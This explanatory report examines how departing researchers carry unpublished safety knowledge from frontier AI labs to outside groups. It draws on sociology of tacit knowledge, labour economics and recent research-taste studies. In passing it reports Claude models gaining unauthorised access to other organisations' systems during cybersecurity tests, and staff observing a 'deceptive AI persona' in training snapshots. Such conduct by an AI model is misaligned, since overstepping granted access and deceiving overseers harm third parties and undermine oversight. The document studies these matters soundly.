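# How departing researchers carry AI safety know-how from frontier labs to outside research

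## What do safety researchers at frontier labs know that outsiders do not?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three employ safety researchers, who study how the models could cause harm and how to prevent it. Outside research is safety research done at universities, nonprofits, government institutes and startups that don't train frontier models. A leaver is a researcher who has left a frontier lab, whatever their reason and whatever they did next. Much of what lab researchers learn is never published, and some of it gets out only when one of them changes jobs. How much a leaver can bring to outside research depends on what the labs know.

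The division is fairly new. Less than a decade ago, a university could afford the few graphics chips needed to train a language model. Companies now build the leading models in private. The news outlet Transformer points out in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that they also do a growing share of the safety research.

The tasks of Anthropic's alignment team, according to its web page *Alignment*, include building the methods and datasets that train the model Claude to be honest and harmless, and testing how Claude behaves across many circumstances. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote that people in jobs like theirs "see risks before anyone else". OpenAI had fired them a week earlier. Korbak had worked on whether people can still monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning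 it writes out before it answers. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni worked on tests for misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend.

Safety researchers at frontier labs know things outsiders do not partly because they work with models that the public does not have yet and may never get. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that staff at both companies feared what some of these models could do. Outsiders without special access cannot check whether that fear is justified. Staff also observe models during training. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it had to ask the company about a "deceptive AI persona" that staff had seen in early snapshots of a model (METR,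 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

Safety researchers at frontier labs also have incident records and the computing power to search them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, they found a fourth case in a batch that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Universities could not have run that search because they do not hold the transcripts.

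### Five kinds of unpublished knowledge

Lab researchers' unpublished knowledge falls roughly into five kinds, and a departing researcher can take four of them away in memory.

The exception is documents, code and data. Like published papers, these hold codified knowledge, which is written down in a form that others can use without meeting the author. For its 2025 review, METR received the unredacted risk report, a draft internal critique of it, samples of raw test data, and the evidence behind a ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not passed a threshold for autonomy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a report from February 2026, mentions internal test suites for AI research, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a staff survey on model use. A researcher may remember the gist of this material, but not the full contents of a test suite.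 Those details can matter. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of the staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that readers of the summary alone could hardly have caught.

Unpublished results are easier to carry. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An employee who saw that evidence could leave with a fair idea of what conclusion it supported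 and how strongly, even without taking any tables. But METR warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, so a remembered result may be less certain than it sounds.

Negative know-how is knowledge of what people tried and found not to work. A small example comes from Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. The team uses sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which match recognisable ideas. Even a short transcript can activate thousands to millions of these features, far too many to read. Der and colleagues mention that they had tried workarounds "with varying degrees of success", but name only one, in a footnote, before describing their new method. A newcomer to the problem would want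 to know what the other workarounds were and why they disappointed. A colleague could explain this from memory in ten minutes.

The same work gives a glimpse of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have not put into words, or cannot, and that others learn by working alongside them. Der and colleagues describe many of the features as "boring", meaning that they track syntax or the particular words in which a model phrased a decision. Someone who has examined a great many features presumably learns to spot quickly which ones deserve a closer look. Tacit methods move with the person who has them but leave little trace in print, so any published example is indirect.

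The last kind is priorities and research taste. Taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which problems and experiments are worth the effort. Priorities are what a team has decided to pursue or drop, and insiders have an advantage here partly because they learn of these decisions sooner. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems that bear more directly on safety. An outside group that began a reverse-engineering project in spring 2025 may have been taking up work that a leading team was leaving. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also describes the opposite mistake, in which outsiders neglect an obvious direction because they wrongly assume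 that the labs have it covered. A departing researcher can correct either mistake in a conversation, but knowledge of priorities goes out of date quickly, while taste probably stays useful for longer.

### Why safety work stays unpublished

People have proposed five explanations for why labs keep some safety research internal: staff time, competition, misuse, publicity, and the fear of contaminating training data. *On closed-door AI safety research* gathers the fullest evidence on them, drawing on interviews with current and former lab employees. It expresses confidence that labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why.

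Safety work probably goes unpublished mostly because writing a good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model. Calvin French-Owen left OpenAI in 2025 after just over a year, which was enough to rank in the top 30 per cent by tenure because the company was growing so fast (Willison, 2025). French-Owen wrote that most of the safety work there goes unpublished, referring mainly to practical matters such as hate speech and prompt injection (hiding hostile instructions in text that a model reads). Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied in an online discussion that the company does publish most of its work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. The two accounts are broadly compatible. A lead researcher at Anthropic said that colleagues are "generally very free to publish" but weigh the usefulness of a result against the effort of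 writing it up. Der and colleagues say much the same of their own notes, some of which they are "unlikely to ever write a paper about".

Competition is the best documented reason for withholding information. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote to a House of Commons committee that the redactions in METR's report removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for the full text in confidence and saying that the reasoning reinforced concerns that labs put competition before public safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind also holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

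These cases mostly concern material that would help a rival build stronger models. *On closed-door AI safety research* offers the hypothesis that labs also withhold safety techniques, so as to be the only safe supplier on the market. Its closest evidence comes from self-driving cars. In an April 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge and were reluctant to share crash data.

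Some results could be misused if published. For example, attackers could immediately use a working method for bypassing a released model's safeguards. Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for the redactions in its 2025 risk report. METR, which had read the redacted and unredacted versions, agreed that the missing passages fell into those categories, but the harm it went on to describe was helping competitors.

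Researchers disagree about how much labs restrict what they publicize. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao had met none, but later acknowledged that this might be luck, that the company had probably blocked other people, and that an average colleague might feel pressure that Gao ignores. An unnamed former policy researcher at OpenAI found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had grown wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. This evidence comes from a handful of people, most of them anonymous, describing conditions in 2025 or earlier.

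Of the reasons for labs to keep quiet, the fear of contaminating training data has the least support. Public writing about misbehaving AI ends up in the training data of later models, which might learn the behaviour from it. The researcher Alex Turner coined the phrase "self-fulfilling misalignment" for this. In principle the risk gives labs a safety reason for secrecy, but none of the employees quoted in the essay mentions it, and Turner doubts that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of other words.

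None of these accounts gives a figure for how much of this knowledge is unpublished. The essay ends by calling for a study of how often labs publish safety papers compared with other papers, which would be a first step toward an estimate.

### What the labs do publish

The gap is easy to overstate because labs publish a lot of their safety work. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 50 posts from the alignment team, 35 from interpretability and 39 from the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities. Labs also release system cards, long documents that describe how a new model did in tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has nearly sixty pages on misalignment before an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of the models. METR judged the redactions in the 2025 report reasonable on balance, and thought that publishing the missing details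 would have done safety little good, or some harm.

Labs also publish disappointing results. Der and colleagues reported that their new method was worse than the old one at picking out a given turn of a conversation from ten, getting 74 per cent right compared with 95 per cent for the old method. Google DeepMind's team had posted negative results on sparse autoencoders before it announced its change of course. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may catch less. Another is that recent misbehaviour by Claude and other systems calls for forensic work on its causes. Outsiders can use this information to choose projects,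 even if the team's priorities had already been shifting for a year when the update appeared.

Still, the company chooses what to show. METR's reviewers wrote in May 2026 that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report, they would probably have disagreed with its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. They agreed in the end because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

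### How the rest gets out

Unpublished knowledge leaves a lab through conversations, job moves, contracts with outside evaluators, and papers, once someone has time to write them.

Contracts give outsiders the most access, on terms the lab agrees to. For its work in autumn 2026, METR saw performance data on unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. The access changed what METR could conclude. METR's staff agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Other engagements involve less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"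 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing.

Conversation takes less effort and is much harder to trace. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which presumably favours people who live near the labs. Conversation is also risky for the person sharing information. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The company spoke of a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The three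 say they believe they stayed within the mandates of their jobs and the norms of the time. They also report that former colleagues are now afraid to work with outside groups as they used to.

Researchers who leave a frontier lab lose access to new models and new incident records on their last day, but they keep what they already know. Researchers also move into labs from outside. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside group that studies misalignment, and Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

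## Why does some know-how travel only with people?

Even if a frontier lab published all its results, including failures, outsiders would still lack some of what its researchers know, because some parts of a skill are hard to write down and others may be impossible to. Philosophers and sociologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, often by watching one group of scientists try to repeat another group's work.

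### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. He set it out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but can't say which features they recognised. Cyclists who start to tip steer in the direction they are tipping, along a curve that depends on their speed and how far they have tipped. Polanyi worked out the formula and observed that knowing it would not teach anyone to ride.

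Polanyi thought that scientists learn much of their trade by watching an experienced person and copying what they do. An apprentice can absorb rules that the master has never put into words. Having the right equipment doesn't replace this kind of learning. *Personal Knowledge* describes a machine for blowing light bulbs, new to Hungary, that failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, even though an identical machine was working well in Germany.

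Knowledge can stay unwritten for different reasons, which the British sociologist Harry Collins described most fully in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Often people have simply not written it down, perhaps because they are protecting a lead, ran out of space in the paper, or assume that readers already know it. In other cases they don't know that they know it. An experimenter does a step in a particular way out of habit, unaware that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. Some knowledge can't be written down in a form that a learner could use. Collins includes bodily skills here, such as balancing on a bicycle, and the social sense that a cyclist needs in traffic, where the unwritten rules vary from city to city and people learn them by living there.

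What a frontier lab could do to share this know-how depends on why it hasn't been written down. If staff haven't had time to write it up, the lab can give them time, and the know-how can spread without anyone resigning. Habits that nobody has noticed tend to become apparent only when someone else tries the work and fails, or comes to watch. If a skill is hard to put into words, an outside group has to hire someone who has it or send someone to work alongside a person who does.

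### A laser, a crystal and a bomb

Collins's best-known evidence concerns the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a powerful and fairly simple gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to build one, and traced where each had got its information. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone, and all those that did succeed had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. Contact with a go-between who knew the literature but had never built one didn't help, and even contact with a builder didn't guarantee success.

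Secrecy was part of the reason. Scientists with a working laser would answer a visitor's questions truthfully and volunteer nothing more. But laboratories also passed on knowledge that neither side knew about. One electrical lead had to be short for the laser to work, and builders who copied an existing layout got this right before they understood that the length mattered. Readers of the published papers had no reason to pay attention to the lead's length.

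The study covers only a handful of laboratories during the laser's first few years. It shows that nobody in the group had built one from the literature, not that doing so was impossible. The difficulty also didn't last, since engineers came to understand the design and companies sold finished lasers. Personal contact probably matters most while a technique is new, and frontier safety research is nearly always new.

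The sapphire case lasted much longer. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want mirrors with a very high Q because they add less noise. Around 1980, a group at Moscow State University reported extremely high values for sapphire. Western laboratories failed to match them for about twenty years, and some Western scientists doubted the figures.

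For *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins did fieldwork in the United States and watched experimenters at the University of Glasgow. The Glasgow group got results comparable to Moscow's in 1999, after members of the two groups had visited each other. Through the visits, the Glasgow experimenters learned small practical details, such as which thread to hang the crystal from and how to grease it, sometimes with grease from their own skin. They also learned how long a good experimenter would keep trying. The published measurement had not given them grounds to believe it, but those who had worked with the Moscow scientists came to trust their skill, which made it reasonable to carry on after a bad week.

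Collins therefore proposed that experimenters state in their papers how hard a measurement had been, including how long it took and how often it failed. A reader would then know whether a month of failures meant that the result was wrong or was normal for that kind of work. Frontier labs could do this for their own methods with very little effort.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took the argument furthest in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They drew on interviews with dozens of current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mainly in the United States, and on the histories of several countries' bomb programmes. The laboratories had decades of documents and elaborate computer models of explosions, but designers said the models were approximations, and that learning when to trust them took years of working beside experienced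 colleagues and correcting their own judgement through real tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing stopped and the designers retired, the skill could fade until a country would have to reinvent part of it, and that nuclear weapons could to that extent be uninvented.

Their historical evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists still needed until August 1949 to test a copy. But they also had to produce the plutonium, which takes years however good the drawings are. The British case counts against the idea that people are enough. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, yet Britain's programme, which began in 1947, did not test a bomb until 1952. The interviews also have a weakness, because weapons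 designers who feared a test ban had a professional interest in saying that no archive could replace them.

AI safety research differs from all three cases in that its experiments are mostly computer programs, and a program that runs in one building will normally run in another. An outside group that has the code, the data and the model can repeat an experiment without meeting its author, so codified knowledge should be more useful to outsiders than it was in laser physics. But the group usually can't learn from the code which other experiments the author considered, or why those looked like a waste of time.

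### When a star scientist moves

Collins, MacKenzie and Spinardi studied technologies that were hard to copy, which may make personal contact look more important than it usually is. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2011) provides a broader test. It uses moves among medical researchers to examine whether scientific knowledge is "embodied" in individuals or "in the air".

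Their sample consisted of 9,483 elite academic life scientists. They took articles and patents that a scientist had produced before moving to a new institution, and tracked how often people near the old and new locations cited them before and after the move. For comparison, they used similar work by elite scientists who had not moved. The move changed where the author worked but not the articles, which anyone at the new location could already have read.

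Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist moved, other scientists' articles at the new location cited the star's work much more often, while article citations at the old location barely changed. Patents at the old location did cite the star's work less, especially the star's own patents. The researchers suggest that knowledge may need more face-to-face contact to reach industry than to reach other academics.

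The rise at the new location fits what Collins saw. People made more use of work that was already in print once its author worked nearby. The lack of change at the old location counts against the stronger claim that knowledge leaves with the person who has it. Former colleagues had evidently absorbed the published work well enough to keep using it. If frontier labs are similar, a departure could help outside research a good deal while setting back the lab's remaining scientists rather little.

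Still, citations are a weak measure of know-how. A new colleague may cite an article out of courtesy, or because a conversation at lunch brought it to mind, without having learned a technique. A university may also recruit a star because it is already expanding in the star's subject, in which case some of the extra citations would have come anyway. The comparison with scientists who stayed put can't fully remove that problem. These scientists also published most of what they found, whereas a researcher leaving a frontier lab knows more that is unpublished but has a duty to keep some of it confidential.

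### What research taste consists of

Once anyone can rerun an experiment from its code, the remaining tacit knowledge is largely taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste to include choosing problems and experiments and interpreting results, but its test covers only the part that comes after the problem is chosen. It measures taste by the computing time a researcher needs to reach a given score, so someone who needs 20 hours on a graphics chip has twice the taste of someone who needs 40. By this measure, doubling a researcher's taste saves as much time as doubling the computer's speed, which explains why people with less computing power than a frontier lab might want taste badly.

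Skill at choosing problems is harder to score, and most accounts of how people learn it come from researchers' own recollections and advice. In *You and Your Research* (1986), the mathematician Richard Hamming described joining the chemists' lunch table at Bell Labs and asking them what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on interpretability, suggested writing down a list of project ideas, asking a mentor to score each one out of ten, and talking through the disagreements. This gives feedback quickly, whereas a research project can take months or years to show whether it was a good idea, so a person who learned only from their own projects would get very few lessons in a career. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes much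 the same argument in *My Research Process* (2025) and treats a good mentor as a source of quicker feedback.

Negative know-how also helps researchers develop taste. Journals and conferences favour work that succeeded, so a newcomer who learns from papers sees many projects that worked and hardly any that failed. Someone on a large team sees colleagues drop projects every month and hears why.

A frontier lab therefore has several advantages as a place to develop research taste. It runs many projects at once, and its computers return results sooner. Junior researchers can easily put questions to senior colleagues who have seen how earlier models behaved. These advantages are inferred from how people say they learned. Nobody appears to have measured whether researchers develop taste faster in a frontier lab than in a good university group, and the labs also hire people who already had good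 taste.

### How far do safety researchers agree?

If taste is a real skill, experienced people should often reach the same verdict on a proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this for AI safety. Its main aim was to find out whether AI models can judge research proposals, which required human judgements for comparison.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety from the MATS fellowship and from Constellation, an independent research centre. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. For each question, four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often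 one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Preferences compared | Number of comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 370 | 53% |
| After discussion, any confidence | 353 | 49% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 65 | 68% |
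| Final benchmark: strong confidence and a gap of at least 2 points | 85 | 77% |

At first, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance would predict, and discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was clear only for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, and those made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. The 77 per cent in the last row is the paper's estimate of expert performance on its benchmark of 92 pairs, which the team selected because one researcher saw a large difference between the proposals. It shows that researchers can often recognise the same clear winner, but it doesn't measure how often they agree about safety research in general.

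Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, caused 23 per cent of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, more than any other single cause. Another 21 per cent came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17 per cent one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A departing researcher could probably help with the factual expectations, having seen some of the relevant techniques tried. It is less obvious that a lab's way of weighing importance is better than anyone else's.

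This test may understate how much taste researchers share. They sometimes judged proposals outside their specialism, and some had been in the field for only six months. A commenter on the forum post that announced *TASTE* worked out that reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. Researchers choosing their next project would take days. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test also couldn't show whether the majority was right, and a confident minority could have had the better judgement.

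### If AI supplies the methods

The AI models did worse than the people. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and the others that Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range of chance. In the same month, another study connected with Anthropic found that AI agents beat experienced researchers at a different part of the job.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour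 training the model, received a score from several public benchmarks, and then tried again.

For comparison, 28 people submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed about 10 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the agents' best method closed 67 per cent.

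The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it because the scores are noisy. The 28 people may also not include the strongest in the field, and researchers at frontier labs might have had more time and resources to develop better ideas. A second comparison avoids some of these problems. The team ran 30 searches that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets reached similar scores. For this sort of problem, an experienced person's hunch about where to start gave no advantage that the team could detect.

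The agents posted every result, including poor ones, to a shared forum with the code attached, and each began a new session with only written notes to go on. When the team removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap instead of 23.3. Removing the initial literature survey lowered the result by nearly nine percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes mean little. But for a problem with a clear score, a complete written record seems to replace much of what a human team keeps in its members' memories.

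People had made the important choices before the agents began: which ten failures to study, which benchmarks measured them properly, and how much loss of general ability would disqualify a method. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

Other tests from autumn 2026 suggest that this division is roughly right, but that the boundary is moving. Models already have experimental taste where feedback is quick. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts attempt eight AI research tasks, with at least two experts on each, and used the best attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half the computing time. By this measure, the best models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025, although the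 quality of their final results has grown more slowly, with a doubling time of a little over 14 months.

Models look weaker at choosing what to work on. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, asked for small follow-up experiments, and had other AI agents attempt all 415 proposals. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but the models that proposed them were poor at telling which these were. A model's top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but there was no evidence that it did better than the first experiment the model had written down. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

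*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a different weakness when it compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with the papers that four research communities went on to publish in 2026. The models found the directions each community was working in but rarely arrived at its concrete approaches. Part of the conflict may come from the scoring, which rewards a model for matching what researchers did, not for having a better idea. However, human experts who didn't know which proposals came from models also gave the models' proposals lower marks, especially for their chances of success.

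If models keep producing methods faster than they learn to judge them, people who can judge them will be the scarce resource in safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how, without such people, AI agents could produce a badly misleading estimate of whether the next model is safe, even with no intention of sabotage, because so much alignment work is hard to check. Researchers can use a benchmark to identify a poor training method within the hour, but they have no comparable test for whether they chose the right thing to measure.

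Outside groups should now look to departing researchers more for their knowledge of which failures deserve a benchmark, because it keeps its value longer than a training recipe for a well-understood failure. Such a recipe loses much of its value when an agent can search for a comparable one at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new in the most capable models, and people who work at a frontier lab or recently left one are the most likely to have seen them.

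## How much knowledge moves when skilled workers change jobs?

Nobody appears to have measured what an outside safety group gains by hiring someone from a frontier lab. Economists have studied the same question at ordinary companies for decades, mostly using data on engineers and other technical staff. They call it a knowledge spillover when others benefit from an organisation's research without paying its full value. Their evidence suggests that knowledge does move with people, but that somebody often pays for it, so less of it is free than the word "spillover" implies.

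### Why an employer can't keep everything it learns

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a competitive market would pay for too little research. Information can cost a great deal to discover but almost nothing to pass on. Once it exists, people benefit most if everyone can have it free, but a company that expected to give away its results would have little reason to pay for the research. Companies therefore keep results secret or claim legal rights over them, so fewer people use the results than could.

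Neither secrecy nor the law fully protects a company's knowledge. A company that uses its knowledge in a product reveals some of it to anyone who studies the product, and its staff can take what they know to other firms. "Mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information," Arrow wrote. The law can only partly prevent this because it is very hard to distinguish one piece of information from similar ones.

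Arrow also saw a problem for buyers of information, who can't tell what it is worth until they see it and no longer need to pay once they have. Buyers might instead judge it by the average value of information of that kind. An outside group interviewing someone from a frontier lab faces much the same problem. The candidate can't freely describe unpublished work, so the group has to rely on the candidate's published papers and the lab's reputation.

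Arrow counted the leakage of existing knowledge as an advantage, because more people get to use it. The harm comes later, if companies do less research because they can't keep the results to themselves. How far this applies to safety research depends on why a lab does it. A lab that studies jailbreaks to make its own model safer still has the safer model after a researcher takes the method elsewhere. It would have more reason to cut back if it relied on its safety techniques to set it apart from competitors.

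### How economists detect the transfer

Patents provide the clearest evidence. They cite the earlier patents they build on, so if an engineer changes companies and the new employer's patents then start citing the old employer's, some knowledge has probably moved too. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut applied this idea to important semiconductor inventions. They looked at whether later patents from the same region cited these inventions unusually often, and traced the moves of engineers who held many patents. Citations clustered locally only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, so being close together was evidently not enough. Engineers' moves between companies helped to explain where the clustering happened.

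*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examines when companies learn most from hiring, using the patents of engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. Knowledge from the old employer was more likely to reach the new one if the new employer was less tied to its own past technology, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and if the engineer worked outside the company's core area.

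If the same holds for safety research, a young nonprofit should learn more from hiring its first monitoring specialist than a large interpretability group would from hiring another interpretability researcher. Outside groups naturally prefer candidates whose work resembles their own, so they may favor the people who would teach them less.

Patent citations miss knowledge that nobody patents, including what was learned from failed experiments and a sense of which experiments are worth running. Some citations are also false positives, because patent examiners add references to work that the inventor may never have read. Safety researchers mostly write papers and code, so counting patents would show very little of the knowledge they take with them.

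The hiring company's output is a broader measure. If two factories have the same equipment and number of workers, but the one that hired more people from technically advanced companies produces more, the extra output may come from what those people know. Balsvik's *Is Labor Mobility a Channel for Spillovers from Multinationals?* applied this reasoning to Norwegian manufacturing in the 1990s, when 14,400 workers moved from multinationals to other firms. By 2000, 28 per cent of the other firms employed someone with experience at a multinational. Those workers contributed 20 per cent more to their plant's productivity than colleagues without such experience, even after Balsvik adjusted for some of the hidden differences between workers.

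Output can reflect know-how that nobody wrote down, but only if it improves something the company sells. It is also hard to separate knowledge from talent, because multinationals may hire better workers who would have raised productivity at their next plant regardless of what they learned at the multinational. An adjustment like Balsvik's reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Møen (2005), in *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?*, found that technical staff at research-intensive Norwegian companies earned less early in their careers and more later. Møen reads the low early wage as a kind of tuition fee, which engineers accept because the company teaches them things they can sell elsewhere, and which they recover once they are experienced. On this reading, engineers who leave have already paid for part of the knowledge they take with them. Møen concluded that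 the labour market internalises the possible spillovers "at least partially", meaning that the people who benefit from the knowledge pay some of its cost.

Wages that rise with experience could have other causes, since companies sometimes defer pay to keep staff from leaving. Wages also don't reflect benefits that nobody pays for. If a researcher leaves a lab and publishes a benchmark that a hundred research groups use, an economist can learn almost nothing from the researcher's salary about how much the benchmark is worth to those groups.

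### Hiring for a plan the company already had

Organisations often hire people for work they had already planned, which is a problem for all three measures, as it was for the study of star scientists. Suppose a chipmaker decides to make memory chips and then hires a memory engineer from a competitor. A year later, its patents cite the competitor's memory patents. The decision to make memory chips caused both the hire and the citations, since the company's other engineers would have had to read those patents anyway. But an economist who saw the burst of citations after the hire might credit the engineer.

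The same problem affects productivity. A well-run company with a promising product can attract people from the best employers, but its sales would probably have risen even without them. Economists can compare it with companies that looked similar before it hired them, but the earlier data won't show plans that only its managers knew about. Randomly assigning engineers to companies would be the cleanest test, but no company would agree to it.

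This problem is acute in outside safety research. A nonprofit that hires a chain-of-thought monitoring specialist from a lab probably already wanted to study monitoring, or had a donor who did. If it then publishes three papers on monitoring, the new hire doesn't necessarily deserve credit for the choice of topic, but may still have made the papers much better or saved the group a year of failed experiments. To find out, someone would have to look at how the group did the work as well as the topic it chose.

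### What job data show about AI workers

Two recent studies apply these methods to AI workers, using very large collections of employment records from the data company Revelio Labs. Neither study separates safety researchers from other AI workers.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, searched about 460 million job records covering 2010 to 2023 for AI workers. They found about 1.2 million people with a job title or description containing a term such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", and traced their moves into 3,502 listed American companies. Of those companies, 2,189 had hired at least one AI worker from another organisation, and their hires came from nearly 16,000 organisations.

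Wang and colleagues calculated an "AI pool" for each company, which is the average share of AI workers at the firms it hired AI workers from, weighted by the number of hires from each. Suppose a company has hired four AI workers in the past five years, three from a firm where AI workers make up 10 per cent of staff and one from a firm where they make up 2 per cent. Its AI pool is three-quarters of 10 plus one-quarter of 2, or 8 per cent. They tested whether companies with a larger pool had higher sales than others in the same industry and year, after allowing for capital, materials, AI staff and other staff.

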